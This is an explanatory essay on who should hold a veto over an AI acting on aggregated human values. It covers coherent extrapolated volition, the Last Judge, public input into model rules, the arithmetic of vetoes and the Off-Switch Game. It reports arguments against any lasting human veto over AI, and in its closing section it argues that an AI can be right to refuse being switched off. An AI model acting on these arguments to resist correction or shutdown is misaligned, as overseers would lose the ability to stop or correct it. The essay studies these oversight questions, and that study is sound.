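# Who should hold a final veto over an AI acting on aggregated human values

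## What is a value-aggregating AI, and what could a veto over it stop?

A value-aggregating AI combines the values or preferences of many people into one output and acts on it, or its designers intend it to. The output can be a single decision, a rule, a plan, or everything the system will ever do. Aggregation is appealing because a powerful AI has to follow somebody's values, and few people would be content to let its programmers choose them. But a system that acts for everyone can also harm everyone if it goes wrong, so some proposals give a person or body the power to stop it.

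What a veto could stop depends on how the system combines values. Designers have tried to predict what people would want, to draft statements and put them to a vote, and to write rules for commercial AI models with help from the public. Large-scale prediction has only been proposed. The other two methods are in use, though people still decide most of what is done with the combined values.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

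In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should do what people would agree on wanting if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". The proposal is usually called CEV.

"Volition" has a technical meaning here. Suppose one of two boxes holds a diamond, and Fred asks for box A because he wrongly believes the diamond is in it. His decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would ask for that box if he knew the facts. Extrapolating a volition means working out what someone would choose after corrections of this kind. Fred's choice of box needs only one correction, but a moral question needs many. Yudkowsky used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is today.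 At a short distance, Fred would agree as soon as someone explained it, but at a long distance he would find his own extrapolated wish incomprehensible.

"Coherent" refers to how the AI combines the extrapolated wishes of different people. It would act where those wishes agree strongly and hold back where they diverge. This differs from a majority vote because the strength and clarity of preferences also count. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60%. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on Arbital, a wiki about making AI systems pursue the right goals, gives two contrasting cases. Nearly all humans might want the AI to prevent them from being turned into paperclips, so it would do that. They might never agree on pizza toppings, so it would not intervene in that choice.

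Yudkowsky also proposed that the system should need more agreement to steer humanity into one particular future than to rule one out, and that it should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" If the predictions became too scattered or contradictory, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way.

All this is only a starting point. Once the AI had a usable estimate of what humanity wants, humanity's extrapolated volition could rewrite the AI's rules or replace the AI. Yudkowsky came to doubt his own rules of influence before he finished the essay, because he worried that they would make such a rewrite too hard. The possibility of a rewrite or replacement complicates a veto. A person who approves the system on its first day is approving a method for choosing its successor, and may have no idea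 what the successor will be.

Nobody has built a CEV system. Arbital's article on CEV advises against trying it as a first project, because even phrases such as "know more" carry value judgements, and the AI would need to learn what people mean by them before it could begin. It recommends starting with an AI that performs a limited task, and suggests that a project's members might agree in advance to attempt CEV second.

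### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine is an existing tool for helping groups find common ground, presented by Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind in *Science* in 2024. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Members of a group write down their opinions on a topic, and a language model trained for the task drafts 16 candidate statements for the group. For each member, a model predicts how that member would rank the 16. The Schulze method, a voting rule that compares options two at a time, picks a winner from the predicted rankings, and the machine discards the other statements.

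This process runs four times, and the real members rank the four winners. The Schulze method then combines their rankings to select the final statement. The members read only four of the 64 drafts, because models of them have eliminated the other 60. Groups that used the machine in a citizens' assembly moved towards a common position, but Chooi and colleagues object that the voting rule favours majorities.

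AI tools that combine people's judgements produce text, which changes nothing until somebody acts on it. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, think this text can guide people like a compass but should not bind anyone. They place the tools in a history that runs from the opinion polls of the 1930s, through online platforms where participants rate one another's statements, to language models that predict how people would rate statements they have never read. At every stage, someone chose the question, the participants and the method of combining answers, and these choices shaped the result. They conclude that no collective will exists independently of the procedure for finding it.

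A veto makes sense where an output takes effect unless somebody objects. If Revel and Pénigaud are right, each output should take effect only after people decide in favour of it, and a power to object leaves the machine with too much power. The Habermas Machine becomes part of a value-aggregating AI in the full sense only when someone rejects their advice and ties the winning statement directly to a law or a budget.

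### Public input into the rules of AI models

The third method works on the documents that AI companies write to set out how their models should behave. Anthropic's is called Claude's Constitution and OpenAI's is the Model Spec. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) calls both of them AI constitutions. Developers may use the text to generate training data and to score the model's behaviour afterwards, so an edit to the document can affect much of what a later model does. Only these two companies publish stand-alone documents of this kind, and employees write most of the text.

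For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers gathered principles from a representative sample of US adults, turned them into a "Public" constitution and trained a language model on it. They trained a second model on Anthropic's own constitution for comparison. As far as they knew, no one had fine-tuned a language model on collectively sourced principles before.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes the most recent exercise that appears to have changed a company's rules. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's existing Model Spec. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual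 or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

That figure is a weaker endorsement than it sounds, because OpenAI chose the prompts, the participants had to read English, and the ranking model had itself learned from data about human preferences. More important for the question of a veto, OpenAI decided which changes to make. Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposals. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and set others aside "based on principle or feasibility", without taking the final wording back to the participants.

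Later exercises have gathered opinions but not produced rules. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans for the *Anthropic Public Record* and found that 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes talks with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which the company hopes "might inform" Claude's constitution. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment among the company's means of gathering public feedback. A few employees still decide what these documents say, and Frazier (2026), in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, judges that such experiments fall well short of what the documents' importance demands.

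### What counts as a veto

A veto is the power to stop an output but not to replace it, and the person or body with that power is the veto-holder. Suppose an AI surveys a city's residents and sets the city's budget from their answers, with $35 million for buses. A mayor with a veto can stop the budget. A mayor who can change the figure to $25 million has a power to amend, and one who can order the AI to pay for a stadium that no resident asked for has a power to command. OpenAI's internal review was more than a veto by this definition, because its staff reworked proposals as well as rejecting them.

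Designers who want a check on CEV have deliberately limited it to approving or rejecting the result. Arbital suggests a safeguard in case most of humanity would want something monstrous even after extrapolation. The AI would also extrapolate the volition of the people who contributed to the project, and use it to approve or reject the first result, but not to make detailed corrections. As a simpler check, the article suggests having one human look at the output and answer 1 to proceed or 0 to stop. If the answer is 0, the programmers learn nothing else. This is close to Yudkowsky's Last Judge, a person who looks at the AI's predicted outcome and answers only yes or no.

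The limits are this strict because corrections can be used to take over. A programmer who can see the result and adjust the system can keep adjusting it until it produces what the programmer wanted all along and no longer reflects everyone else's values.

A simple power to reject can do the same if the holder may use it often enough. Suppose the budget AI produces a new draft after every veto, the drafts vary at random, and the mayor accepts only a draft in the top tenth by the mayor's own preferences. This will take ten drafts on average, and the mayor will have changed the budget a great deal without writing any of it. Arbital's procedure guards against this by allowing only two attempts. The second follows a fixed rule, which removes from the extrapolation those people who would act with no concern for others if they had unchecked power. The designers would also keep the judging volition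 from considering whether the second attempt might be better, so that the veto depends only on whether the first is too horrible to permit.

### Five choices that make one veto differ from another

The word "veto" settles very little until a designer has made five further choices.

A veto may cover the launch of the AI, its individual decisions, or changes to its own rules. A veto over rule changes matters a great deal for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), since the system may rewrite itself, and a veto over the launch alone would expire before the most important decision.

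A veto also depends on what its holder can see. A full plan may be too long for anyone to read, and a summary may leave out the harmful part. Arbital adds that, with a superintelligence, a detailed simulation of the future could contain material that manipulates whoever looks at it. Yudkowsky's problem of distance also applies, because a person who sees an incomprehensible result cannot easily tell whether it is wise or the result of an error.

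A designer must also decide how long a veto lasts. It may be permanent, or it may be suspensive, meaning that it lapses after a set time or when the proposal passes again.

Somebody may have the power to overturn, or override, a veto. The override threshold is the share of votes needed to do this. If nobody can override the veto, it is absolute.

Finally, the design has to specify what happens after a veto. The AI can shut down, it can try again, or the status quo can continue. Under Arbital's procedure for CEV, the AI makes a second attempt, then shuts down safely while people rethink.

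Three cities could each announce that the mayor has a veto over the budget AI and mean very different things by it.

| Choice | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the mayor can stop | The launch, once | Any single item, every year | The whole budget, every year |
| What the mayor sees | A complete trial budget | The full draft and the survey answers | A two-page summary |
| How long a "no" lasts | For good | 60 days | For good, for that draft |
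| Who can overturn it | Nobody | Two-thirds of the council | Nobody |
| What happens next | The AI shuts down and the council writes the budget | Last year's figure stays until the veto lapses | The AI produces a new draft |

The mayor of City A has one day, before the launch, to veto the whole project, and has no power over the AI afterwards. If the AI produces a sound trial budget and then a ruinous one four years later, the mayor cannot veto the second budget.

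In City B the mayor can interfere every year but can permanently block almost nothing. A veto on the bus budget delays it by 60 days, during which residents may notice what is happening and councillors may change their minds, but anyone willing to wait will outlast the veto. Budget items also depend on each other. If the AI has cut road repairs to pay for buses, and the mayor blocks the cut but not the increase, the budget no longer balances, and a veto over single items starts to look like a power to amend.

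City C has come close to putting the mayor in charge. The mayor can reject drafts until one suits, and no one can override the rejections, so the residents' answers matter only as far as the mayor tolerates them. But this mayor also sees the least, controlling the headline figures while knowing almost nothing about the hundreds of smaller items behind them. The mayor could therefore dominate the budget and still miss a harmful clause.

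### Why the status quo is not neutral

Before the launch, a veto is a fairly safe option that leaves things roughly as they were. The city has a budget that people wrote, and if the mayor stops the AI, the council carries on. The old budget may be bad, but the AI had no part in it.

Once the AI is running, "as they were" no longer has an obvious meaning. Suppose the last budget written by people gave $40 million to roads and $20 million to buses. Last year, the AI gave $20 million to roads and $40 million to buses. This year it proposes $25 million for roads and $35 million for buses. The mayor cares mainly about roads and is considering a veto.

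If a veto restores the last budget written by humans, roads get $40 million and the mayor should veto. If it keeps last year's budget in force, roads get $20 million, less than the AI proposes, and the mayor should accept the proposal. If it leaves the city with no budget, the buses and road crews stop, and the mayor would veto only in desperation. The mayor, the proposal and the formal power are the same in all three cases, so whether the veto gets used depends on the fallback.

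In the second case, a veto would have protected the AI's own past output. The proposal would have partly corrected last year's shift, so blocking it would have preserved the larger error. Vetoes over changes to the AI's rules have the same problem, because blocking a change leaves the current rules in place and the AI keeps spending under them. A holder who finds a fault in those rules cannot fix it with a veto that applies only to new proposals.

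The effect of a shutdown also changes over time. In the first year, it returns the work to the people who did it before. After ten years, those people may have retired and the city may not have replaced them. Yudkowsky saw a related danger in AI design. He favored starting with as few extra rules as possible, partly because rules that have become part of the structure are harder to remove than they were to add.

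Even in CEV, a "no" can mean that the AI intervenes to stop people from doing something. Yudkowsky imagined that humanity's distant future selves might come to value cheesecake immensely, for reasons nobody today could follow. He thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to prevent them from destroying existing cheesecakes.

A designer who wants the veto to work after launch therefore has to specify the fallback in advance, keep it working, and state whether the veto holder can stop the AI's current actions as well as its new proposals.

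## Why put a check on an AI that already acts on everyone's values?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a plan to have an AI do what people would agree on wanting if they knew more and thought longer. Under the plan, the AI would shut down or replace itself with something else if that extrapolated wish were for no such AI to run. It would also look for outcomes that people were going to regret, and change its rules before people came to regret them. Anyone's good reason for saying no should therefore already be reflected in the AI's decision, so also giving someone a veto seems to count that person's view twice.

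But this solution depends on the AI correctly extrapolating what people want. An AI that misreads what people want will probably also misread whether they want it switched off. Yudkowsky himself raised this problem in 2004, when he asked what would happen if the system worked as its programmers designed it and still harmed people.

### The Last Judge

One remedy is to look at the predicted outcome before starting the AI permanently. Yudkowsky suggested that the programmers might do this themselves or appoint a Last Judge, "someone chosen for their tolerance and broad-mindedness", to do it for them. The Judge would answer only yes or no. The AI cannot start until the Judge says yes, so a Judge who cannot decide, or cannot make sense of the prediction, has in effect refused.

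Limiting the Judge to a single yes or no prevents the Judge from designing the future. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," Yudkowsky wrote. In his view, programmers who tinkered with a running CEV would be taking over the world, but anyone is free to stop work they have begun. For the same reason, he chose not to write a bill of rights into the AI. He admitted that 80% of extrapolated humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, and that a list of rights could rule this out. But he expected that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. A Last Judge makes the list unnecessary, because the Judge can reject a monstrous result when it appears.

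If the programmers can keep shutting the system down, rebuilding it and trying again, they can use the off switch to steer the future. Yudkowsky calculated that choosing among three candidate systems gives the chooser log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future, which he thought tolerable. Choosing among sixteen would give 4 bits, and he thought a team that needed so many tries was incompetent. Arbital gives another reason to stop early. If a dozen versions fail and the next one passes, it probably still has flaws that nobody can see.

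Yudkowsky's general safety rule was to trust nothing until you see that it works better than you do, so the programmers should keep checking the AI until it is better than they are at checking whether an AI works sensibly. He left whether a person would still have to look, as a Last Judge, as a question for future theory, and he warned that a Last Judge would be hard to set up safely.

### Should the past have a veto over the future?

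Yudkowsky worried that a good future might fail the test. He asked readers to imagine Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Some would be horrified that the federal government had forced abolition on the states. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but he thought most would recoil from interracial marriage and might question whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. With a veto, the Americans of 1800 could have stopped these changes.

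Yudkowsky concluded that something about the far future is certain to horrify people today, however good that future is, because moral progress means giving up things that people now consider normal. If he was right, horror is poor evidence that the AI has failed. The Judge has to distinguish a bad future from one that is better than the Judge can appreciate, and he offered no method for this.

One of Yudkowsky's examples shows how hard the Judge's decision could be. Suppose an AI acts on each infant's own extrapolated wishes. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult human, so the infant might grow into some other kind of mind. The Judge sees the grieving parents, reads the philosophical case for letting infants develop in their own way, and must decide whether to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky did not expect this to happen, but he admitted that if he wrote down ten such questions, he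 would not get them all right.

The comparison with 1800 only partly undermines the case for the Last Judge. A visitor from 1800 would misjudge the marriage laws of 2000 but could tell that people were still alive. People can answer broad questions about the future, such as whether everyone is dead, far more reliably than detailed ones, such as whether its marriage laws are good. A veto therefore does least damage when its holder considers only the broad question. But a one-bit answer cannot enforce that restraint, because the Judge would return 0 whether everyone was dead or the Judge merely disliked the marriage laws.

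Yudkowsky's rule that the AI should be slower to act on a "yes" than to heed a "no" applies to the AI's own calculations, not to the Last Judge. As the AI extrapolates further, its predictions become less certain and harder for living people to follow. He wanted both problems to weaken "do this" much faster than "don't do that", so the AI could heed warnings from future selves too distant to give it instructions. A Last Judge reverses this by giving the present a veto over the future.

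A similar preference for stopping underlies his claim that anyone can say no before the launch and leave humanity "no worse off than before". But refusing can also harm people if a rival is about to launch something worse, or if people are dying of diseases the AI would have cured. Yudkowsky partly conceded this when he wrote that, after several failed attempts, it might still be better to continue than to "give up and let humanity perish".

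### Checking for errors and the temptation to override

Arbital's version uses the ancient Greeks instead of the Americans of 1800. Suppose the Greeks had invented superintelligence. If they had programmed in their own values, they would have asked for glorious deaths in battle, but they wisely build a CEV system instead. If they look at its answer before running it, they see a future without such deaths and are appalled and tempted to override it. If they refuse on principle to look, a mistake in the system goes unnoticed and the AI turns their world into paperclips.

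Arbital describes this as a trade-off between safety and moral hazard, which here means the temptation to take control of the future after seeing what it holds. Greeks who refuse to look at the result may lose everything. If they look and can edit it, they can impose heroic death on every later generation, but if they can only refuse it, the worst they can do is leave Greece as it is. A one-bit check therefore removes the worst of the temptation and keeps much of the protection. To keep any other information from getting out, Arbital suggests that the volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0.

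Because of this secrecy, the programmers cannot fix the fault after a 0, since nobody can tell them what it was. They cannot even be sure there was a fault, because a shocked volunteer could return a 0 even if the code had no error.

### A vote for the people who paid for it or built it

In a 2010 online comment, Yudkowsky wrote that he was also looking favourably on a veto for donors to his organisation, the Singularity Institute. The AI would extrapolate and combine the donors' wishes, and the result could reject the whole process but not control its details. He proposed weighting donors by the percentage of income they gave, or by some other measure of effort. Weighted by income, someone who gave $3,000 out of $30,000 would count as much as someone who gave $300,000 out of $3 million.

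Arbital's later procedure extends the vote from donors to everyone who contributed to the project. It deals with the fear that 90% of people, even after extrapolation, would want a world in which they could create artificial people and hurt them. The usual reasons for deferring to a majority give out here. Being fair to the majority would mean being unfair to the artificial people, and the contributors have no reason to think the majority's answer wiser than their own. The procedure has six steps:

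1. The AI extrapolates the wishes of everyone on Earth. If any extrapolated person worries about the coming check, the AI deletes the worry, so that the check cannot influence the answer.
2. The AI extrapolates the contributors alone, weighted by how much each contributed, and takes a yes or no from them. The vote settles only whether the result is too horrible to allow.
3. If the contributors say yes, the AI acts on everyone's extrapolated wishes.
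4. If they say no, the AI extrapolates everyone again as a fallback. This time it leaves out whatever in people would ignore the wishes and welfare of others if it had unchecked power.
5. The contributors give a yes or no on the fallback, and the AI acts on it if they approve.
6. If they refuse again, the AI shuts down safely, and the people involved rethink or follow a course they agreed on beforehand.

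Arbital defends the fourth step as poetic justice. If Alice would act unilaterally against everyone else, she has no grounds to complain when they unilaterally leave that side of her out. The defence of the last step is that fairness does not require people to run a machine they would regret building.

In this procedure, the AI predicts how contributors would vote if they were better informed, and no living person votes. This has an advantage over a Last Judge, who is a living person and shares the prejudices of the age. Ancient Greeks, for example, might have stopped caring about death in battle if they had been better informed. But the AI predicts the vote with the same techniques it used to predict what everyone wants, so if those techniques are faulty, the vote is faulty too.

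### How the check can fail

In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* (2023), Thomas Cederborg gives an example of a predicted judge going wrong. The programmers extrapolate a man called Steve and give the resulting mind a veto. Their method rests on a mistaken assumption about what a human mind is, so it picks out something that depends on Steve's neurons but is not Steve. This mind understands exactly what has happened and dislikes the AI's goal. But it knows that it did not start out human, and it feels so uneasy about blocking a project humans began that it lets it go ahead. The real Steve does not object, because he does not understand the fault. The AI does not object either, because its goal comes from the designers' definitions, including their faults.

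Cederborg argues that an obvious safeguard, requiring the extrapolated mind to approve of the method that produced it, could make matters worse. A mind that cares only about its own existence will approve of any method that creates it. A mind that sees a flaw in the method will disapprove, and the safeguard will screen it out. If the AI's goal rests on the same flaw, the safeguard will have removed the minds most likely to veto the AI.

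These are thought experiments, and Cederborg does not estimate how likely they are. They count most against proposals like the donors' veto and the contributors' vote, where the AI has to predict the judge. Using a living person as the judge avoids the mistake about Steve, but perhaps not every shared assumption, since programmers who choose their own Judge may well pick someone who finds the same things obvious.

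Other objections in the essay also apply to living judges. Reckless people who are certain they have found the right goal could remove the check. Careful people might reasonably decide that the check was broken and launch without it if the judge kept refusing while a rival team prepared to launch an AI with a goal already known to be terrible. The secrecy of a one-bit check makes this more likely, because the team sees only a row of zeros and can't tell whether the goal is bad or the check is broken.

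Cederborg also warns that a veto can create false confidence. A driver who believes that a seatbelt prevents all injury would be safer without one. Similarly, if a team launches an AI only because it trusts the veto, and the veto fails, the veto helped cause the disaster. He then compares the veto to brakes, which can save a driver from a crash but let the driver reach somewhere much worse. A check that catches every error in building the AI could help a team achieve a bad goal precisely.

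Cederborg still thinks a sensible design team might be better off with a judge, just as a sensible driver is better off with a seatbelt. He objects to people who treat the judge as a reason to stop examining the goal.

### The case for no lasting human veto

Some people want humans to give up the veto once AI is good enough. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a pseudonym of Matthew Adelstein, argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. These AIs would reason about ethics and change their values when they found good arguments. They would follow objective moral truths if any exist. Otherwise, they would act on a compromise among the views people would reach after ideal reflection, with each view weighted by its number of supporters. In that case, the proposal closely resembles CEV.

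The essay compares a human veto over such an AI to an amateur's veto over the moves of chess champion Magnus Carlsen, which would not improve his play. If an AI makes better decisions than people do, it will be right in most disagreements with them, so each veto is more likely to introduce an error than to remove one. Human review could also be too slow for decisions that must be made at machine speed.

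A more troubling argument is that people would veto the moral corrections they most need. Every past society made grave moral errors, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first exception. The errors that survive are likely to be those people least want to correct, such as ignoring the suffering of wild animals or, in future, of digital minds. People would probably ignore an AI that merely advised them to take such suffering seriously, and if they had a veto, they would use it to block these corrections, as the people of 1800 would have blocked the ones they needed.

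The essay sets demanding conditions for handing over control. The AI would need stable preferences, a willingness to keep revising its values, skill at philosophy, enough intelligence for the decisions it would make, and a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work such as running a company. People would also need strong evidence that it was not hiding other aims. Before any full transfer, humans would make the big decisions in consultation with AI for a period.

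Bentham's Bulldog would also keep several ways to stop the AI. If the transfer comes early, humans should be able to take back control through a legal process comparable to a constitutional convention. To prevent one company from seizing power, governments might require the leading AI models from different developers to agree on a plan, which would give each model a veto. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether a human veto should last after the AI has proved itself. In Forethought's September 2026 podcast *Should We Hand Off the Most Important Decisions to AI?*, Adelstein and the host discussed whether people should keep the power to reverse the transfer or "tie ourselves to the mast".

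The chess comparison assumes that everyone can see who the better player is. Carlsen's games end in wins, losses and draws, so even an amateur can check his record. In the essay's sequel, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog concedes that answers to philosophical questions generally cannot be verified. One proposed test is to ask professional philosophers whether an AI is better than the best humans. But a worthwhile AI should sometimes reach conclusions that people do not hold, and a philosopher who finds one absurd faces the Last Judge's problem of not knowing whether the AI is ahead of them or broken.

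The comparison also conflates two kinds of veto. An amateur who can block any move will ruin Carlsen's game, but one who can only stop the match if an impostor takes Carlsen's place will do little harm and may be useful. Bentham's Bulldog has a strong case against a veto over individual decisions, provided the AI really is better, but a much weaker case against a veto for the rare occasion when something has gone wrong with the AI itself.

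### Can a faulty aggregation find its own fault?

Giving an AI control without a veto would be safer if the AI could detect its own mistakes and stop. An AI following coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would detect some of them. If people's predicted wishes were too scattered or contradictory, it would refuse to guess, and if it could not predict human moral judgements at all, the project would fail early and harmlessly. Both problems would appear as uncertainty, which the AI can measure.

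An AI that is confidently wrong gives no such signal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about a dispute between two AI safety organisations, gives the example of an AI that tries to satisfy human preferences and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It is unsure which colour people like best but has no doubts about the paperclips, so it might consult people conscientiously about the colour and never ask whether they want paperclips. Cederborg argues more generally that nobody can rely on an AI to notice that it has the wrong goal, because the AI has no other goal to judge that one against.

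A flaw in one proposed method of aggregation shows how this could happen without any error in the code. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a model in which delegates for different views bargain in an imaginary parliament, and a delegate chosen at random becomes dictator if the bargaining fails. Suppose most people value a good future at +1, an empty one at 0, and hell at −100, but 1% of the population wants hell for everyone else. For the other 99%, the expected value of failed bargaining is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100), or −0.01. Even an empty future would be better for them, so the 1% can demand almost everything in return for agreeing to a deal.

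An AI could run this procedure perfectly and still give control of the future to the cruellest 1% of the population. Cederborg pointed out this flaw, and Yudkowsky accepted it in a 2023 addition to Arbital's article. He wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV.

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Cederborg suggests a change to the aggregation method that doesn't involve the judge. The AI should count a preference about Steve only if it reflects concern for Steve's well-being, or if Steve would approve of counting it. This would give each person a small veto, within the aggregation, over what others want done to them. A later essay, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, argues more broadly that the underlying problem is the idea of an AI that does whatever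 a group wants.

Repairs and vetoes both depend on someone looking at the system from outside. People found the parliament's flaw by comparing its result with a standard that the procedure did not supply, which was that nobody should end up in hell. Arbital recommends a similar comparison, since the designers have probably extrapolated badly if their extrapolation finds no coherent human wish to avoid being killed by a paperclip-making AI. An outside judge can be less intelligent than the AI and still be useful, as long as the judge knows a few answers that the AI ought to get right.

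### Which errors could a veto catch?

Mistakes in building the system are the easiest errors to catch. Suppose a programmer reverses a sign in the city's budget AI, and the system gives the most money to whatever residents want least. The trial budget closes every fire station. The mayor can reject it without understanding how the system aggregates values. A CEV system that unexpectedly planned to make paperclips would have the same kind of error, and a Last Judge would be well placed to stop it.

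If the method is faulty, the AI does what its designers specified, but they specified the wrong thing. For example, residents might score each item from 0 to 100 and the AI might add up the scores. Residents who give their favourite 100 and everything else 0 will outweigh those who answer moderately. The mayor will probably notice if half the budget goes to a stadium, but an extra 3% for the stadium will look like an ordinary difference of opinion. The mayor also has to be a real person, or at least not a product of the same method.

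Capture of the inputs is harder to see. Suppose a bus company fills the survey with invented residents, whose answers raise bus spending from $20 million to $35 million. The AI adds up the answers correctly, and $35 million is plausible. A mayor who sees only the budget has no reason to object, so a veto can guard against capture only if its holder has the right to inspect how the AI got its data. CEV would model people's minds instead of surveying them, so the holder would need to know whose minds the AI included and how it weighted them.

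A veto does little against an error that its holder shares. The Americans of 1800 might have rejected a good future because it allowed interracial marriage, and many of them would have approved a terrible one because it kept slavery. The holder also depends on the AI for a preview of what its plan would do. If the AI never learned that people value privacy, it may not mention that the plan would abolish privacy.

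A veto also cannot add what the AI leaves out. If the budget AI never proposes the clinic that a poor district needs, the mayor can reject every line in the budget and the district will still have no clinic.

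## Would a human veto-holder prevent more harm than it caused?

A veto-holder can err by letting a bad output through or by blocking a good one. A stricter veto-holder will let fewer bad outputs through but block more good ones, so judging a veto requires counting both the disasters it prevents and the benefits lost when it blocks good outputs. Those lost benefits are easy to overlook because nobody finds out what they would have been.

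### What an extra screener does

Companies face the same trade-off, because managers approve some bad projects and turn down some good ones. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways of organising people who make these mistakes. In a hierarchy, every screener must approve a project, while in a polyarchy, one screener's approval is enough.

Suppose each screener approves 90% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, and two screeners make their errors independently. If both must agree, 81% of good projects and 4% of bad ones get through. If either can approve a project alone, the figures are 99% and 36%. Adding a second screener who can block projects therefore keeps out most of the bad projects that the first would approve, but also some good ones. A later paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), extends the analysis to committees, which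 also take up time and delay decisions.

A value-aggregating AI and its veto-holder form a hierarchy of two, in which the AI chooses an output and the veto-holder screens it again. But the drop from 20% to 4% depends on the two making different mistakes. If the veto-holder shares the AI's blind spots, the second screening will add little.

### When one veto-holder is worth having

Let p be the chance that an output is harmful, s the share of harmful outputs that the veto-holder blocks, and f the share of good outputs that the veto-holder blocks by mistake. Let H be the loss when a harmful output takes effect, and B the loss when the veto-holder blocks a good one.

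Without a veto, the expected loss per output is p·H. With a veto, it is p·(1 − s)·H for the missed harms plus (1 − p)·f·B for the false stops. The veto helps if it lowers the expected loss, which simplifies to:

p·s·H > (1 − p)·f·B

Suppose that 2% of the budget AI's plans are harmful and that each harmful plan costs the city $100 million. The mayor stops 80% of the harmful plans and 10% of the good ones. Without the veto, the city expects to lose $2 million per plan. With the veto, it expects to lose $0.4 million per plan from harmful plans the mayor misses, plus 0.098 times B from good plans the mayor stops, where B is the loss from stopping one good plan.

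If blocking a good plan costs $1 million, the total is $0.498 million, about a quarter of the loss without a veto. If it costs $30 million, the total is $3.34 million, and the city would be better off without the veto. The veto stops saving money once B, the cost of blocking a good plan, reaches about $16 million. The veto is easier to justify if that cost is lower, as it would be if the veto could only delay plans.

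The other quantities matter just as much. In each case below, the mayor stops 80% of harmful plans and a harmful plan costs $100 million.

| Case | Harmful plans (p) | Good plans stopped (f) | Cost of a false stop (B) | Expected loss without veto | Expected loss with veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap false stops | 2% | 10% | $1 million | $2 million | $0.498 million |
| Expensive false stops | 2% | 10% | $30 million | $2 million | $3.34 million |
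| Expensive but rare false stops | 2% | 3% | $30 million | $2 million | $1.28 million |
| Very reliable AI | 0.1% | 10% | $1 million | $0.1 million | $0.12 million |
| Untested AI | 30% | 10% | $30 million | $30 million | $8.1 million |

The third case favors the mayor, since someone who vetoes less often will usually also miss more harms. The fourth supports the chess comparison made by Bentham's Bulldog. The mayor is as skilled as before, but the AI makes so few errors that the mayor's mistaken vetoes do more harm than the correct ones prevent. In the fifth, the AI is so unreliable that the veto is worth having even though each mistaken veto does a lot of harm.

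In the first case, about 86% of the mayor's vetoes block good plans, because good plans are so much more common than bad ones. The veto is still well worth having. Evidence that most vetoes were mistaken therefore doesn't establish that the veto did more harm than good.

A mayor who vetoes at random stops harmful and good plans at the same rate, so s equals f and both cancel from the condition. Random vetoes help only if the AI's plans do more harm than good on average, and in that case the city should switch the AI off.

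### When should an AI accept a veto?

The arithmetic so far assumes that the AI obeys the veto. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an AI that is trying to serve a person would have reason to obey. In their game, a robot is considering an action but does not know how much the human would value the result. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

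Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A human who always judged correctly would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a human who always chooses correctly is never worse for a robot than the alternatives, whatever its beliefs about the action. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good, because the human's decision resolves that uncertainty.

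If the human makes the wrong choice at a rate e, deferring is worth 6 × (1 − e) − 4 × e, or 6 − 10e. At e = 0.4 this equals 2, the value of acting at once, so the robot should defer only to a human who errs less than 40% of the time.

The threshold depends on how confident the robot is. If it gives the action a 95% chance of being good, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10e, where e is the human's error rate, so the robot should defer only if the human errs less than 5% of the time. When gains and losses are equal, a robot that leans towards acting should defer only to someone who is wrong less often than it expects to be wrong itself, which for a completely certain robot means a human who never errs.

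An AI can be right not to let a human switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. Refusing to be switched off is dangerous when the AI is certain and mistaken, for example about the value of paperclips.

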